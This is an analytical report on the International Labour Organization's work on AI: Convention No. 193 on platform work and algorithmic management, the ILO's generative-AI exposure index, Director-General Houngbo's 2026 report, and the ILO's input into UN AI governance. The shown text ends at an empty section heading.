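# The International Labour Organization in international AI governance

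## What is the ILO, and what can it do about AI?

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the United Nations agency for work. Governments founded it in 1919 because they believed that lasting peace depends on social justice, and it now has 187 member states, according to Digital Watch's profile, *International Labour Organization*. It is best known for its treaties on matters such as forced labour, working hours and the right to join a union. Its goal is "decent work", by which it means productive work with fair pay, rights, social protection and a voice for workers.

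The ILO took up AI because of its effects on work. Companies use software to assign, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers, a practice known as algorithmic management, and generative AI can do much of what many office workers do. The ILO has responded with a treaty, research and many speeches. It has also tried to get labour questions into texts that others write, including the Global Digital Compact (the agreement on digital cooperation and AI that UN member states adopted in 2024) and the declarations of G7 and G20 labour ministers. Across these forums it promotes a "human-centred approach", a phrase from its 2019 Centenary Declaration that means steering technological change towards people's capabilities, rights and jobs.

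### Who decides

In most UN agencies, only governments vote. In the ILO, employers' and workers' organizations vote alongside them, an arrangement called tripartism. Each member state may send four delegates to the International Labour Conference, which meets every June in Geneva: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. Delegates vote as individuals, so a country's worker delegate can vote against its government. The Conference is the ILO's highest decision-making body, and a treaty needs two-thirds of the votes cast there to be adopted.

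Between Conferences, the Governing Body runs the organization. It has 56 full members: 28 represent governments, 14 represent employers and 14 represent workers. It largely sets the Conference's agenda, and so largely controls which new treaties are considered. It also elects the Director-General, who heads the Office, the ILO's permanent staff.

Gilbert Houngbo of Togo has been the ILO's Director-General since October 2022. The Governing Body re-elected him on 16 November 2026 with 51 votes and 5 abstentions, according to 王's Chinese-language report *国际劳工组织总干事洪博获连任* (2026). His second term runs from October 2027 to September 2032. Xinhua's *Gilbert F. Houngbo re-elected as ILO Director-General* (2026) lists the impact of AI on work among his commitments for that term.

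A Director-General does not need to ask the members before giving speeches, choosing the theme of his report to the Conference, directing research or building partnerships. He cannot adopt a standard or commit any state to anything. The Director-General's report for 2026, the ILO's *A moment of choice* (2026), is about AI and carries the standard notice that its views do not necessarily reflect the ILO's policies. The Governing Body also monitors his projects. The ILO's *Report of the Chairperson of the Governing Body for the period 2025–26* (2026) records that members discussing the Global Coalition for Social Justice, an alliance of governments, agencies and other partners, wanted it to remain "a platform for cooperation and not a mechanism for implementation".

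### What each tool obliges a state to do

International labour standards are either Conventions, which bind the states that ratify them, or Recommendations, which give non-binding guidance. Everything else the ILO produces has less legal force than either.

| Tool, strongest first | Who adopts it | What a state must do |
|---|---|---|
| Convention, ratified | The Conference, then the state itself | Comply in law and practice, report regularly, answer to the ILO's supervisory bodies |
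| Convention, not ratified | The Conference | Put it before the national authority that could act on it, usually parliament, and report on its own law when the Governing Body asks |
| Recommendation | The Conference | The same two duties, with none to follow its content |
| Conference declaration or conclusions | The Conference | Nothing enforceable; the text guides the Office's work and records what the three groups agreed |
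| Conclusions of a technical meeting | The participants; the Governing Body then approves their circulation | Nothing |
| Research | The Office | Nothing |
| Report or speech | The Director-General | Nothing |

The duties in the second row come from Article 19 of the ILO's Constitution, and they are light. If a country's parliament rejects a Convention, its government only has to describe its law to the ILO from time to time. Ratification brings heavier duties, but the ILO still cannot fine anyone. A committee of independent experts examines each state's reports and publishes non-binding opinions. Other members or Conference delegates can file a complaint, which may lead to a commission of inquiry. In the most serious cases, such as Belarus and Myanmar, the Conference has adopted measures against a state under Article 33.

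States are bound only by what they ratify, with one exception. ILO membership alone obliges a state to respect the fundamental principles and rights at work: freedom of association and collective bargaining, freedom from forced labour, child labour and discrimination, and a safe and healthy workplace. ILO texts on AI refer to these rights so often because they are the only labour rights that the organization can expect every member government to respect.

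### Convention No. 193, from gap analysis to treaty

The Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193) is the only ILO treaty with explicit rules on algorithmic management. It covers work that people get through apps and websites, such as ride-hailing, food delivery, or online data work.

In October 2022 the ILO brought together experts from unions, platforms and universities. Fairwork, a research project that studies conditions in platform work, reports that platform representatives and some government officials would not agree that a convention was needed. The Governing Body still put platform work on the agenda of the 2025 Conference and told the Office to identify gaps in existing standards.

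The ILO's *A normative gap analysis on decent work in the platform economy* (2023) examined whether each standard protects the self-employed, since many platforms classify their workers that way. The Office saw no gap in the Conventions on forced labour, child labour or freedom of association, because these protect "any person" or all workers. The employers' group disputed part of this, arguing that the right to collective bargaining depends on an employment relationship. The Conventions on wages cover only wage earners, and the one on dismissal excludes the self-employed. No existing standard addressed algorithmic management for any worker, whether employed or self-employed.

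In March 2023 the Governing Body chose a "double discussion", in which two successive Conferences debate a text before the final vote. The 2025 Conference agreed that the result should be binding, which Human Rights Watch's *ILO commits to global standards on Gig work* (2025) called a breakthrough. On 12 June 2026 delegates adopted the Convention by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions.

The governments of the United States and New Zealand voted against, and fourteen others abstained, including Australia, Canada, India, Japan and the United Kingdom, according to Bot Populi, a site on digital justice. If both delegates of each government voted, these sixteen governments account for 4 of the 8 votes against and 28 of the 36 abstentions, which leaves at most 12 employer and worker delegates who withheld support. So the hesitation came mainly from governments, and only governments can ratify.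 Several of these sixteen have very large platform markets.

#### What it requires of automated systems

Three articles in the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) deal directly with automated systems. Article 13 requires states to make platforms tell workers and their representatives, before work starts, that automated systems monitor or evaluate workers or generate decisions about their work, and how far those systems affect their conditions or access to work. Article 13 does not require platforms to hand over their algorithms, and Article 24 requires states to protect commercially sensitive information.

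Article 14 requires "responsible use" of automated systems, consistent with the fundamental principles and rights at work, and leaves each state to decide what that means.

The most concrete provision, Article 15, lets a worker request a written explanation of any significant automated decision that harms their working arrangements and access to work. The worker can also obtain a review "as appropriate", but only of decisions that withhold money, suspend or deactivate an account, or end the engagement. States must ensure "appropriate human involvement" in both the explanation and the review. For example, a driver whose app suddenly offers fewer trips could find out whether ratings or cancellations played a part, but on a plain reading could not demand a review, because a reduction in trips is not one of the listed decisions.

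The value of Article 15 depends on how those two uses of "appropriate" are interpreted. The fullest legal analysis so far is *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* by De Stefano (2026), a law professor in Toronto who assisted the Workers' Group during the negotiations. De Stefano argues that review must mean meaningful review by a person with the power to reverse the decision, not a second automated pass over the same data with the same logic. This reading is sensible, but the article does not spell it out, and a government under pressure from platforms could settle for less. The negotiating record will not help much either. De Stefano explains that Articles 14 and 15 came out of closed-door talks between the employer and worker spokespersons, so there is little record of what they meant.

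#### Whom it leaves out

The Convention covers employees and the self-employed, in formal and informal work, though Article 2 lets a state exclude "limited categories" of platforms or workers after consulting employers and workers. The larger omission comes from its definition of a digital labour platform as an entity that uses automated decision-making to organize or facilitate services at a client's request. A warehouse worker whose scanner sets the pace, or a nurse whose hospital schedules shifts by algorithm, does not usually work for such a platform and so gains nothing from Articles 13 to 15. The same is true of most employees under algorithmic management.

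*Same Algorithm, Different Rights?*, a post on a Wolters Kluwer legal blog, objects that although platforms made these systems visible, that does not show that the risks exist only there. It is hard to find a principled reason for limiting the treaty to platforms. The negotiators wrote about the platform economy because that was the item the Governing Body had placed on the agenda.

Other critics object to how the Convention handles platform work itself. RIPESS (2026), a network of solidarity-economy organizations, welcomed it as a historic victory but described it as a floor of rights that leaves an "extractive business model" in place. Hiriyur (2026), in *Why ILO's New Convention On Platform Work Falls Short On Gender Inclusion*, objects that the text does not account for the several disadvantages that workers from marginalized groups face at once. The wording largely supports her objection.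 The Convention prohibits discrimination in general terms and gives migrants and refugees their own article, but it mentions women only in a clause on how to read masculine grammar.

#### Ratification

The Convention does not bind any state yet. It comes into force twelve months after two states have registered their ratifications, so the earliest possible date was June 2027. It is unclear whether any state had ratified by early December 2026. BWI's *Mauritius*, a report from the global federation of building workers' unions, describes a meeting in September 2026 at which union leaders urged the Mauritian labour minister to ratify. In *ILO adopts convention governing platform workers*, Littler, a law firm that represents employers, says it thinks ratification is unlikely in the United States and more likely in many European countries.

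### The 2025 exposure index

The ILO's research does not bind states, but ministers and journalists quote it far more often than they quote Conventions. The ILO's most important figures on AI come from *Generative AI and jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by researchers at the ILO and a Polish research institute. The paper estimates each occupation's exposure, meaning how far generative AI could technically perform the occupation's tasks.

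The researchers started from a Polish list of nearly 30,000 job tasks and gathered more than 50,000 human judgements of how far AI could automate a sample of them, according to Harrington's *What ILO's Global Index tells us about GenAI and jobs*. A small group of international experts then discussed the results over several rounds. AI models helped to even out disagreements between experts and people who do the jobs. According to Aix-Marseille University's summary, the team used this work to build a store of task ratings and an AI assistant that drew on it to predict scores for the tasks in ISCO-08, the international classification of occupations.

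Each occupation then has a set of task scores and is classified by their average and how widely they vary. Occupations in Gradient 4, the highest, have a high average and little variation, meaning that AI could do most of the job. Those in Gradient 1 have a low average but wide variation, so a few tasks are highly automatable and the rest are not. Gradients 2 and 3 lie between, and other occupations count as minimally exposed or not exposed. The last step is to add up how many people work in each occupation and divide by total employment.

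About a quarter of the world's workers are in an occupation with some exposure to generative AI, and 3.3% are in Gradient 4. Clerical jobs score highest. Párraga Pérez (2025) notes in *Generative AI and Jobs: A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* that women and workers in rich countries are more exposed. In high-income countries, 41% of women's jobs are exposed, compared with 28% of men's, largely because women hold so many of the clerical jobs.

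The "quarter" counts everyone in an exposed occupation, whatever share of their work AI could do, and someone in Gradient 1 may have only a few such tasks. It is not a forecast of job losses, because it leaves out cost, regulation, internet access and whether employers want the technology. The task list comes from Poland, and a clerk in Nairobi may do quite different tasks from one in Warsaw. The index also excludes robotics, so manual workers' prospects are worse than it suggests if robots improve. Generative AI has advanced a long way since the tasks were rated, so the scores probably understate what it can do today.

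### What is scheduled

The ILO's next steps on AI are all among the weaker actions it can take. From 13 to 17 April 2026 it held a technical meeting on AI in manufacturing, a sector with almost 500 million workers. Participants from 54 countries adopted what the ILO describes as the first tripartite conclusions on the subject. The conclusions recommend training, safety measures and stronger social dialogue, the ILO's term for negotiation, consultation or exchange of information among governments, employers and workers. According to the union federation IndustriALL, the specific assignments went to the Office, which is to collect data and circulate good practice, including collective agreements. The Governing Body was due to decide in November 2026 whether to allow the conclusions to be circulated. The June Conference also promised a meeting of experts on AI and social dialogue, which IndustriALL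 counts as a gain for the workers' side.

The most important event ahead is the 2027 Conference, which will include a general discussion on how countries can use technology to change the structure of their economies, raise productivity and create decent work. The discussion's title does not mention AI, but Houngbo's report presents it as part of the ILO's work on AI. Delegates cannot adopt a treaty in a general discussion, but they can call for one in their conclusions. In the same report, Houngbo asked members in 2026 whether existing standards are sufficient for algorithmic management and workplace surveillance. If delegates decide that they are not, a new Convention would probably take years. Convention No. 193 took more than three and a half years from the Governing Body's first decision to the final vote. At that pace, a Convention covering the other workers managed by algorithms would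 arrive in about 2031.

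## What does Gilbert Houngbo say about AI and social justice, and does his case hold?

Gilbert Houngbo was prime minister of Togo and later president of the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, before he became the first African to lead the ILO. He was elected in 2022 from five candidates, with the backing of the International Trade Union Confederation, according to Scoop's *ITUC Welcomes Election Of Gilbert Houngbo As ILO Head*.

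Houngbo argues that AI will change many more jobs than it destroys, and that governments, employers and workers can still decide whether the change makes societies fairer. Much of this is sound, though often too general to dispute. His claim about jobs is bolder and fits the employment figures so far, but it is a weak basis for policies that will take years to put in place.

### What he has said since 2023

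Houngbo took office a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, but he did not make AI the theme of an annual report until 2026, with *A moment of choice* (ILC.114/I(B)). In it, he writes that he had tied the effects of technology to policy choices and institutions in earlier reports, and had raised the market power of large digital companies in the 2025 report. In 2024 he also wrote a foreword to *Mind the AI Divide*, a joint UN and ILO report on unequal access to AI.

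In January 2026, at a labour market conference in Riyadh, Houngbo talked mostly about managing a transition. He told ministers that governments had to "ensure that jobs come faster than disruption", according to HCAMag's *ILO chief urges ‘human‑centred’ approach to AI and tech disruption*, and asked them to invest in lifelong learning, employment programmes and social protection. In a separate session on AI, he worried about the technological gap between rich and poor countries and warned against treating AI only as a risk. Al Riyadh Daily's *ILO Director-General* (2026) reports that he gave the example of speech-to-text software that helps people with disabilities to work.

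Houngbo devoted only two sentences to AI in *Strengthening the Foundations* (2026), his April statement to the Development Committee, a ministerial committee of the World Bank and the IMF. Much of the rest is about the war in the Middle East. He wrote that the productivity gains expected from AI "have yet to materialize", and that its effect on jobs would depend on how far businesses built it into their work.

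Six weeks later, at the International Labour Conference in Geneva, Houngbo said, "Workers everywhere must be able to share the productivity gains generated by AI," according to Dawn's *Gains generated by AI must benefit workers, says UN* (2026). He named better wages and stronger labour protections as the means. Presumably he was thinking mainly of gains still to come. OATUU, the African trade union federation, reports in *Visit of ILO Director-General to Workers’ Group* that he called for strong ethical rules on AI and urged states to ratify ILO Conventions when he met the Conference's Workers' Group.

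In an interview published in October by the Greek broadcaster Skai, Houngbo argued that Convention No. 193, a new treaty, matters beyond platform work because it proves that governments can regulate technological change. He also proposed judging AI by whether it creates better jobs, stronger businesses and more inclusive societies.

His core position has hardly changed in this time. He keeps saying that technology does not determine the outcome, and that governments, employers and workers should decide it together. But he now puts more weight on regulation and on who gets the gains. Some of that shift is probably due to his audiences, since labour ministers in Riyadh and trade unionists in Geneva want to hear different things.

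Houngbo is making this case while the ILO's resources are shrinking. He won his second term in November 2026 after Spain's labour minister and a former Peruvian foreign minister withdrew from the race. *ILO chief wins second term* (2026), a Reuters report in the Ghanaian Times, also describes a financial crisis at the ILO over unpaid US contributions, which could lead to further job cuts.

### The argument of *A moment of choice*

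Houngbo's report is a little over thirty pages long, and he discloses in it that he used ChatGPT to improve the readability of some passages. The argument comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Technology does not fix outcomes. Policies and institutions shape them.
2. AI is more likely to transform jobs than to eliminate them at scale.
3. Poorer countries may get the disruption before the gains.
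4. So governments, employers and workers should steer AI through rights, employment policy, social protection and social dialogue.

Houngbo relies on history to support his claim that technology does not determine outcomes. The industrial revolution eventually raised living standards, but at first many workers lost their jobs, and others worked longer hours for stagnant wages. Workers shared in the gains only later, with the help of trade unions, collective bargaining and social protection. Few people would deny that policy mattered then or that it matters now. It is less clear how much policy can do in the time available, because Houngbo also writes that AI is spreading faster and reaching further than earlier technologies did.

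Houngbo connects AI to social justice mainly through the distribution of income and work. Early modelling by the ILO and the World Bank suggests that AI may shift income from workers to owners of capital. Rich countries keep the valuable parts of AI production, such as designing models and owning platforms, while many poorer countries supply data labelling and content moderation, often under precarious conditions. He also worries that a few companies' control of information could distort elections, and that workers who follow a machine's instructions all day could lose some of their capacity for judgement and empathy.

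His conclusion has four parts. On rights, he wants the fundamental principles and rights at work to apply wherever software helps to manage people. He cites Samaan's *Governing AI in the World of Work* (2025), an ILO review of AI ethics guidelines, which found that many guidelines deal with work but make little reference to international labour standards. On employment, he supports training but warns that it can raise expectations without leading to a job, so governments also need policies that create work.

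Houngbo wants social protection benefits to belong to the person, so that workers keep them when they change jobs. He acknowledges that more people may need benefits that do not depend on past contributions, just as contributions and tax receipts fall. He mentions levies on platforms, robot taxes and taxes on digital profits as ways to raise money that are under discussion, but does not endorse any of them.

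Houngbo's conclusion relies most on social dialogue, which is also the part that reaches the fewest people. He argues that when workers help design and introduce AI systems, both their rights and the company's productivity tend to benefit. He concedes that national and sectoral dialogue on AI is rare and mostly European. In his April statement, he put the number of informal workers at 2.1 billion, nearly 58% of the global workforce. Many of them have no employer to negotiate with, and few belong to a union.

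### Why poorer countries may get the disruption first

In poorer countries, a smaller share of jobs is exposed to generative AI because so many people work in farming, manual services and small-scale trade. Houngbo argues that this apparent protection is fragile. He draws on two papers from the ILO's work with World Bank economists: *Buffer or Bottleneck?* (2024) by Gmyrek, Winkler and Garganta, which covers Latin America, and *Disruption without Dividend?* (2026) by Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler.

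In poorer countries, many people whose jobs AI could make more productive cannot use AI tools because they lack regular access to a computer or a reliable internet connection.

Someone in a poorer country also tends to do less non-routine analytical work, and more routine or manual work, than a person with the same job title in a rich one. Generative AI raises productivity mostly in analytical work, so estimates that assume a job involves the same tasks everywhere overstate what poorer countries stand to gain.

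The jobs that AI could take over are mostly office jobs. The people who do them usually already have a computer and an internet connection, even in poor countries, so their employers could automate the work with equipment they already own. Job losses can therefore come quickly, while the gains from AI depend on people first getting devices, connections and training.

These losses would be especially harmful because the jobs at risk are among the best available. Clerical work has given many women a way into formal employment, and outsourcing firms have done the same for educated young people. People who lose such jobs often have little social protection. Companies that cannot afford AI may also lose business to those that can.

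The reasoning is good, but it concerns the order of events and doesn't show how large they would be. Where wages are low, an employer has less reason to replace a clerk with software, and Houngbo writes that costs reduce the risk of automation in poorer economies. Outsourced work is more vulnerable, because the client in a rich country has the equipment it needs and can stop buying the service. The gap could also narrow if people without computers find AI useful on their phones.

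### Will AI transform jobs or eliminate them?

Midway through the ILO report, Houngbo writes that AI will mainly transform tasks, "at least in the short term". He omits that qualification from the conclusions, where he writes that AI is "more likely to transform jobs than eliminate them at scale". The qualification matters because his evidence comes from what AI could do in 2025 and from the history of other technologies.

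#### The evidence from tasks

Houngbo argues that an occupation consists of many tasks and that AI usually takes over only some of them. He relies on the ILO's exposure index, in which most of the exposed jobs fall into the lower gradients.

On this account, a job in a lower gradient survives because it includes tasks that AI cannot do, and there are fewer such tasks every year. METR, which tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. It was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

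METR's tasks mostly involve software, so its figures provide little direct evidence about the work of a receptionist or a nurse. But software development is the occupation Houngbo gives as an example of transformation.

The inference from tasks has a second problem, which would remain even if AI stopped improving. If AI took over half of what accountants do, accountancy would survive as an occupation, but a firm with the same amount of work might need fewer accountants. Houngbo writes in his chapter on inequality that higher productivity can displace workers in sectors with stable demand, but he does not apply this point to his conclusion about jobs.

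#### The evidence from history

Earlier technologies created jobs that nobody had foreseen, and Houngbo expects AI to do so too. Employers have made the same argument. Tan (2026), in *Plenary Speech by SNEF President Mr Tan Hee Teck*, told the Conference on behalf of Singapore's employers that industrialization, computerization and automation had each closed businesses and made skills obsolete, but that firms and workers had adapted each time.

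Those technologies mostly took over manual and routine work, which left people free to move into jobs that needed judgement and communication. Houngbo calls AI's reach into non-routine tasks "a significant departure from earlier waves of automation", yet he describes his forecast as "consistent with previous technological transitions". Both statements can be true only if people keep an advantage over AI in whatever new jobs appear, and he does not explain why they would.

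#### The employment figures

The data so far give his case more support. In June 2026 most economic institutions, including the European Central Bank, saw only minor effects on employment, according to Dawn. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) found no discernible fall in total employment.

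Young workers are the exception. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, researchers at Stanford, found in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They do not claim a general collapse, and their paper's title begins *No Widespread Displacement*. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022. In Canada, youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure, so AI cannot be the only cause. But a general slump would not explain why hiring in France fell more in exposed occupations.

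Houngbo cites the Stanford team's earlier results as a sign of possible declines in junior positions. Some of the unions that answered him put more weight on such evidence. Joyce, an Irish trade unionist, welcomed the report in *Speech at the 114th Session of the International Labour Conference* (2026) but pointed out that the number of young workers in Ireland's technology sector had fallen sharply since 2023, amid fears that AI was responsible. An article from EZA, a European network for workers' education, endorses Houngbo's conclusions but calls the risk of job losses "greater than ever".

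Total employment figures may also miss early damage. In his April statement, Houngbo said that labour markets often absorb a shock through weaker hiring and lower real wages before unemployment rises, and that governments which wait for the headline figures may act too late. He was writing about the war in the Middle East, but the same reasoning applies to AI. If a company stops hiring juniors but keeps its existing staff, the change will appear in the French hiring data long before it appears in the headcount.

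So his premise describes the labour market up to 2026 fairly well, at least for workers who already have jobs. It is much less reliable for the early 2030s, when any new Convention resulting from his report would probably arrive.

If his premise failed and AI caused large-scale job losses, his conclusion would still partly hold, but the balance between its four parts would have to change. Rights at work and collective bargaining mainly help people who have work, so his plan would have to rely more on social protection, the part for which he has no settled source of money.

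### What he leaves open

Houngbo does not answer the question about new standards that he put to the ILO's members, and he does not say how to make human oversight work in practice.

He also asks, "Should accountability extend to technology providers?" but does not answer. Many employers buy AI systems off the shelf and remain legally responsible for how they use them, although they may not understand the systems' logic, accuracy or biases. A company that buys a recruitment tool could break discrimination law without being able to detect the fault. The tool's vendor may face no direct scrutiny, and labour inspectors and courts may lack the expertise or data to check the tool.

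There is a good case for holding vendors responsible for faults in their AI systems. A fault in a widely sold system recurs in every workplace that uses it, and the vendor is usually best placed to find and repair it. Convention No. 193 does not help much here because it applies only to platforms. Houngbo suggests data trusts and public intermediaries, through which companies could share information about their systems without giving up trade secrets. These might help to establish what went wrong, but someone would still have to decide who pays.

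His caution is easy to understand, since the groups that run the ILO disagree. Joyce told the Conference that workers want AI systems they can contest, and that collective bargaining over algorithmic management is "essential". In Cotton's *ITF General Secretary's address to the International Labour Conference*, the International Transport Workers' Federation asked to take part in AI governance. Many employers see less need for new law. BDA, Germany's main employers' federation, argues in its *Position paper on AI and algorithmic management at work* (2026) that the EU and its member states already regulate AI at work extensively, and that collective agreements should take precedence over further EU legislation. That paper is about European law and does not respond to Houngbo, but it shows how much the two sides could disagree if he proposed a treaty.

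He avoided that fight by asking questions, and both sides could praise the report. Tan commended its emphasis on dialogue and trust, then turned to the costs that small firms face when they adopt AI. The sharpest complaint came from teachers. Education International's *International Labour Conference* (2026) reports that José Olivera, a Uruguayan trade unionist, objected that the word "teacher" never appears in more than thirty pages. The objection is fair, because the report relies heavily on education and training.

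Houngbo uses "human oversight" more narrowly than people who work on AI safety often do. He means that a person should be able to check what software decides about workers, particularly in recruitment, performance management and surveillance, and about people who depend on public services. In one passage he writes more broadly of oversight in "AI development and deployment" and of "maintaining human control", but his concern is still who must comply with labour law when several companies build and run a system.

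Houngbo does not discuss the possibility that people could lose control of AI systems altogether. The EZA article touches on it by calling for the global community, rather than single companies, to solve "alignment problems", meaning the difficulty of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. A labour agency can reasonably leave that research to others, but a manager's power to overrule a system's decision is of little use if the system does not reliably do what people tell it to do.

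## What has the ILO contributed to the UN's work on AI?

The ILO has mainly contributed research on jobs and some of the wording that the UN uses about AI and work. The Secretary-General's expert group on AI used both in its 2024 final report, but in a text box rather than in its recommendations. The ILO has no guaranteed role in the two UN bodies that grew out of that report. Its role is more secure in an older UN process on the information society, where it was already asking for social dialogue on new technology in 2003.

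### How the Advisory Body worked

The High-level Advisory Body on AI consisted of 39 experts from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They served for twelve months from 26 October 2023, in a personal capacity rather than as representatives of a government, company or agency. They included senior people from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI but nobody from a trade union, whereas worker delegates hold a quarter of the votes at the International Labour Conference.

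The ILO had no seat on the Advisory Body, so it had to contribute through the consultations like everyone else. The Advisory Body received more than 250 written submissions and held 18 "deep dives", expert discussions of single topics, with more than 500 participants in all. One, on 13 May 2024, dealt with the future of work.

The ILO also had a less direct channel to the Advisory Body, through the office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology, Amandeep Singh Gill. The office housed the Body's small secretariat, and Gill was one of the Body's 39 members. During the consultations, the office and the ILO were writing a report on AI and work.

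### *Mind the AI Divide*

The ILO's main documented input is the United Nations report *Mind the AI Divide* (2024), which Janine Berg of the ILO wrote with Mehdi Snene and Lucia Velasco. They thank the participants in the deep dives for their contributions. In the foreword, Gill and Houngbo write that the Advisory Body's consultations had shown that "the world of work is at the heart of the adoption of AI".

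The figures on jobs come from a 2023 ILO study, the predecessor of the 2025 exposure index. In clerical jobs, 24% of tasks are highly exposed to generative AI and another 58% are moderately exposed. In every other occupational group, 1% to 4% of tasks are highly exposed and at most a quarter are moderately exposed. In most regions, women's potential exposure to automation is more than double men's.

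Like the 2025 index, this analysis does not forecast job losses. Berg and colleagues say that whether someone loses their job when a task is automated depends on how central the task is to the occupation, how the employer fits the technology into the work, and whether managers want to keep people to do or oversee the task. They also acknowledge that the analysis leaves out any new jobs AI may create.

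They find that more jobs could benefit from AI than could be automated by it. The share of workers in occupations that AI could make more productive ranges from 10.2% in sub-Saharan Africa to 16.1% in south-eastern Asia and the Pacific. They call this potential "relatively similar" across countries, though the highest figure is more than 50% higher than the lowest. They argue that poorer countries will struggle to realize it without computers, internet connections and skills, an argument that Houngbo later developed.

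M-Pesa, the Kenyan mobile money service, is a hopeful example of how a new technology can create work in a poor country. It created a network of 110,000 agents. But M-Pesa ran on phones that many Kenyans already had, and using AI at work usually requires more than a phone.

#### The AI value chain

The most original part of *Mind the AI Divide* is about the people who make AI. Berg and colleagues describe a value chain, the series of stages through which a product gains value. It runs from collecting and labelling data, through designing and training models, to deploying and maintaining them. As Houngbo also points out, poorer countries mostly get the stages that earn least.

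Labellers mark tumours on scans or sort toxic posts, for example, so that a model can learn from them. Nobody knows how many people do this work, but estimates run to tens of millions. In US studies of online platforms, labellers' median earnings were roughly $2 to $3 an hour, below the federal minimum wage of $7.25. Content moderators, who check what users post, often suffer from anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress after watching videos of murder or child abuse.

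The pay figure of $2 to $3 an hour comes from studies of people doing small online tasks, published in 2017 and 2018, years before ChatGPT. AI companies now also hire doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and check training material at far higher rates, so the figure no longer describes the whole industry.

A more informative comparison comes from India, where workers who did data annotation through platforms earned two-thirds less than employees doing similar work, even before counting social insurance. This suggests that low pay depends a lot on the contract, not just the task. But employment doesn't guarantee good conditions. A case study of an annotation company with offices in Kenya found low pay, insecure work and gender-based violence. Convention No. 193, which came two years later, covers data work that people get through platforms but generally does not help the staff of such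 companies.

The obstacle at the other end of the chain is the cost of training models. OpenAI spent about $78 million on computing power to train GPT-4, and Google spent an estimated $191 million on Gemini Ultra. Countries without an AI industry also lose the skills of programmers who stay home but sell their services online to firms in the United States and Europe. Berg and colleagues call this a "virtual brain drain".

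#### From training to policy

*Mind the AI Divide* sorts occupations by how exposed they are to AI and how well AI complements the people in them, to help governments plan training. Data entry and call centre workers are highly exposed and AI does little to complement them, so they need new skills for different jobs. Radiologists and researchers are also exposed, but they can work alongside AI and need to broaden their skills.

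The idea is sensible, but the categories are not well separated. Psychotherapy falls under "transform and optimize" and radiology under "augment and hybridize", yet the text describes both groups as highly exposed and highly complementary. A ministry could not easily use these categories to decide which kind of training to fund. Berg and colleagues also concede that the framework assumes seamless adoption of AI, which poor countries cannot count on.

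The recommendations fall under three policy pillars:

- **International cooperation.** Countries would share research, training, and computing resources, and agree on one method for measuring AI's effects on occupations.
- **National capacity.** Governments would invest in education and digital infrastructure, and regulate AI in line with the fundamental principles and rights at work.
- **AI in the world of work.** Governments, employers and workers would secure decent work along the whole value chain, retrain and redeploy people whose jobs are at risk, address women's particular needs, and use social dialogue when introducing AI.

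A common method of measurement would be useful, since even the 2025 index relies on a list of tasks from one country, Poland. The ILO's own agenda is clearest in the third pillar, which calls for collective bargaining on the design, deployment and monitoring of AI. The supporting evidence is that workers are more open to new technology in the Nordic countries and Germany, where workplace consultation is strong. Consultation is a plausible explanation, but these countries also support unemployed people fairly generously, which would make workers less afraid of automation.

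The pillars have no budget or deadlines and include little detail on who should do what. Berg and colleagues also don't name any ILO Convention, although several already apply to workplaces that use AI.

### What the Advisory Body did with it

The UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity*, published on 19 September 2024, makes seven recommendations: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network to build developing countries' capacity, a global fund, a framework for training data, and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. None of them mentions work, and the executive summary mentions the ILO only in a footnote.

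The main text gives the ILO slightly more attention. It cites ILO research in a box on AI's economic opportunities, and paragraph 121 lists the ILO among the organizations that should help bring economic, ethical and human rights concerns into AI standards. It still gives larger roles to agencies with a technological or scientific mandate.

| Proposed structure | Organizations named | What the ILO gets |
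|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, as examples of supporting agencies | No mention |
| Policy dialogue | Many UN bodies, each with a subject | A footnote on "sectoral applications and governance", shared with the health and food agencies, among others |
| Summit on AI standards | The ITU and the main technical standards bodies, as leaders | A place among those that "should also be involved" |
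| AI office, staff | The ITU, UNESCO, the UN human rights office and three others, as examples | No mention |
| AI office, steering committee | The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's trade and development body | No mention |

Most of these lists are open-ended, so the ILO could still join. But an agency named in the text has a better claim to staff and money than one that has to ask to join.

#### Shared wording

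The ILO's input is easiest to see in the box on economic opportunities in *Governing AI for Humanity*. In their foreword to *Mind the AI Divide*, Gill and Houngbo warn of what will happen "Without targeted and concerted efforts to bridge this digital divide". The box has "Without focused and coordinated efforts to close the digital divide", and the rest of the sentence follows the foreword almost clause by clause, with synonyms. The box then lists four requirements that are all in *Mind the AI Divide*: skills, digital infrastructure, social dialogue in the workplace, and decent work along the AI value chain.

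Someone most likely adapted the joint report, which cites the Advisory Body's interim report but not its final one. But Gill's office worked on both texts, so it is impossible to say how much of the wording came from the ILO.

The box keeps worker participation, "protecting labour rights", and the often overlooked work of data annotation and content moderation, but drops collective bargaining and the fundamental principles and rights at work. *Governing AI for Humanity* does not mention algorithmic management, which *Mind the AI Divide* discusses in one paragraph. So the parts that remain are mostly those that employers and governments find easiest to accept.

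The box also makes the ILO's research sound more certain than it is. It cites the 2023 study for the view that "in the foreseeable future", AI is likely to assist more workers than it displaces, but that study estimated exposure and was not a forecast. The Advisory Body also did not reconcile this view with the executive summary, which is much less reassuring and warns that more powerful systems "could upend the world of work".

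#### The ILO's treaties

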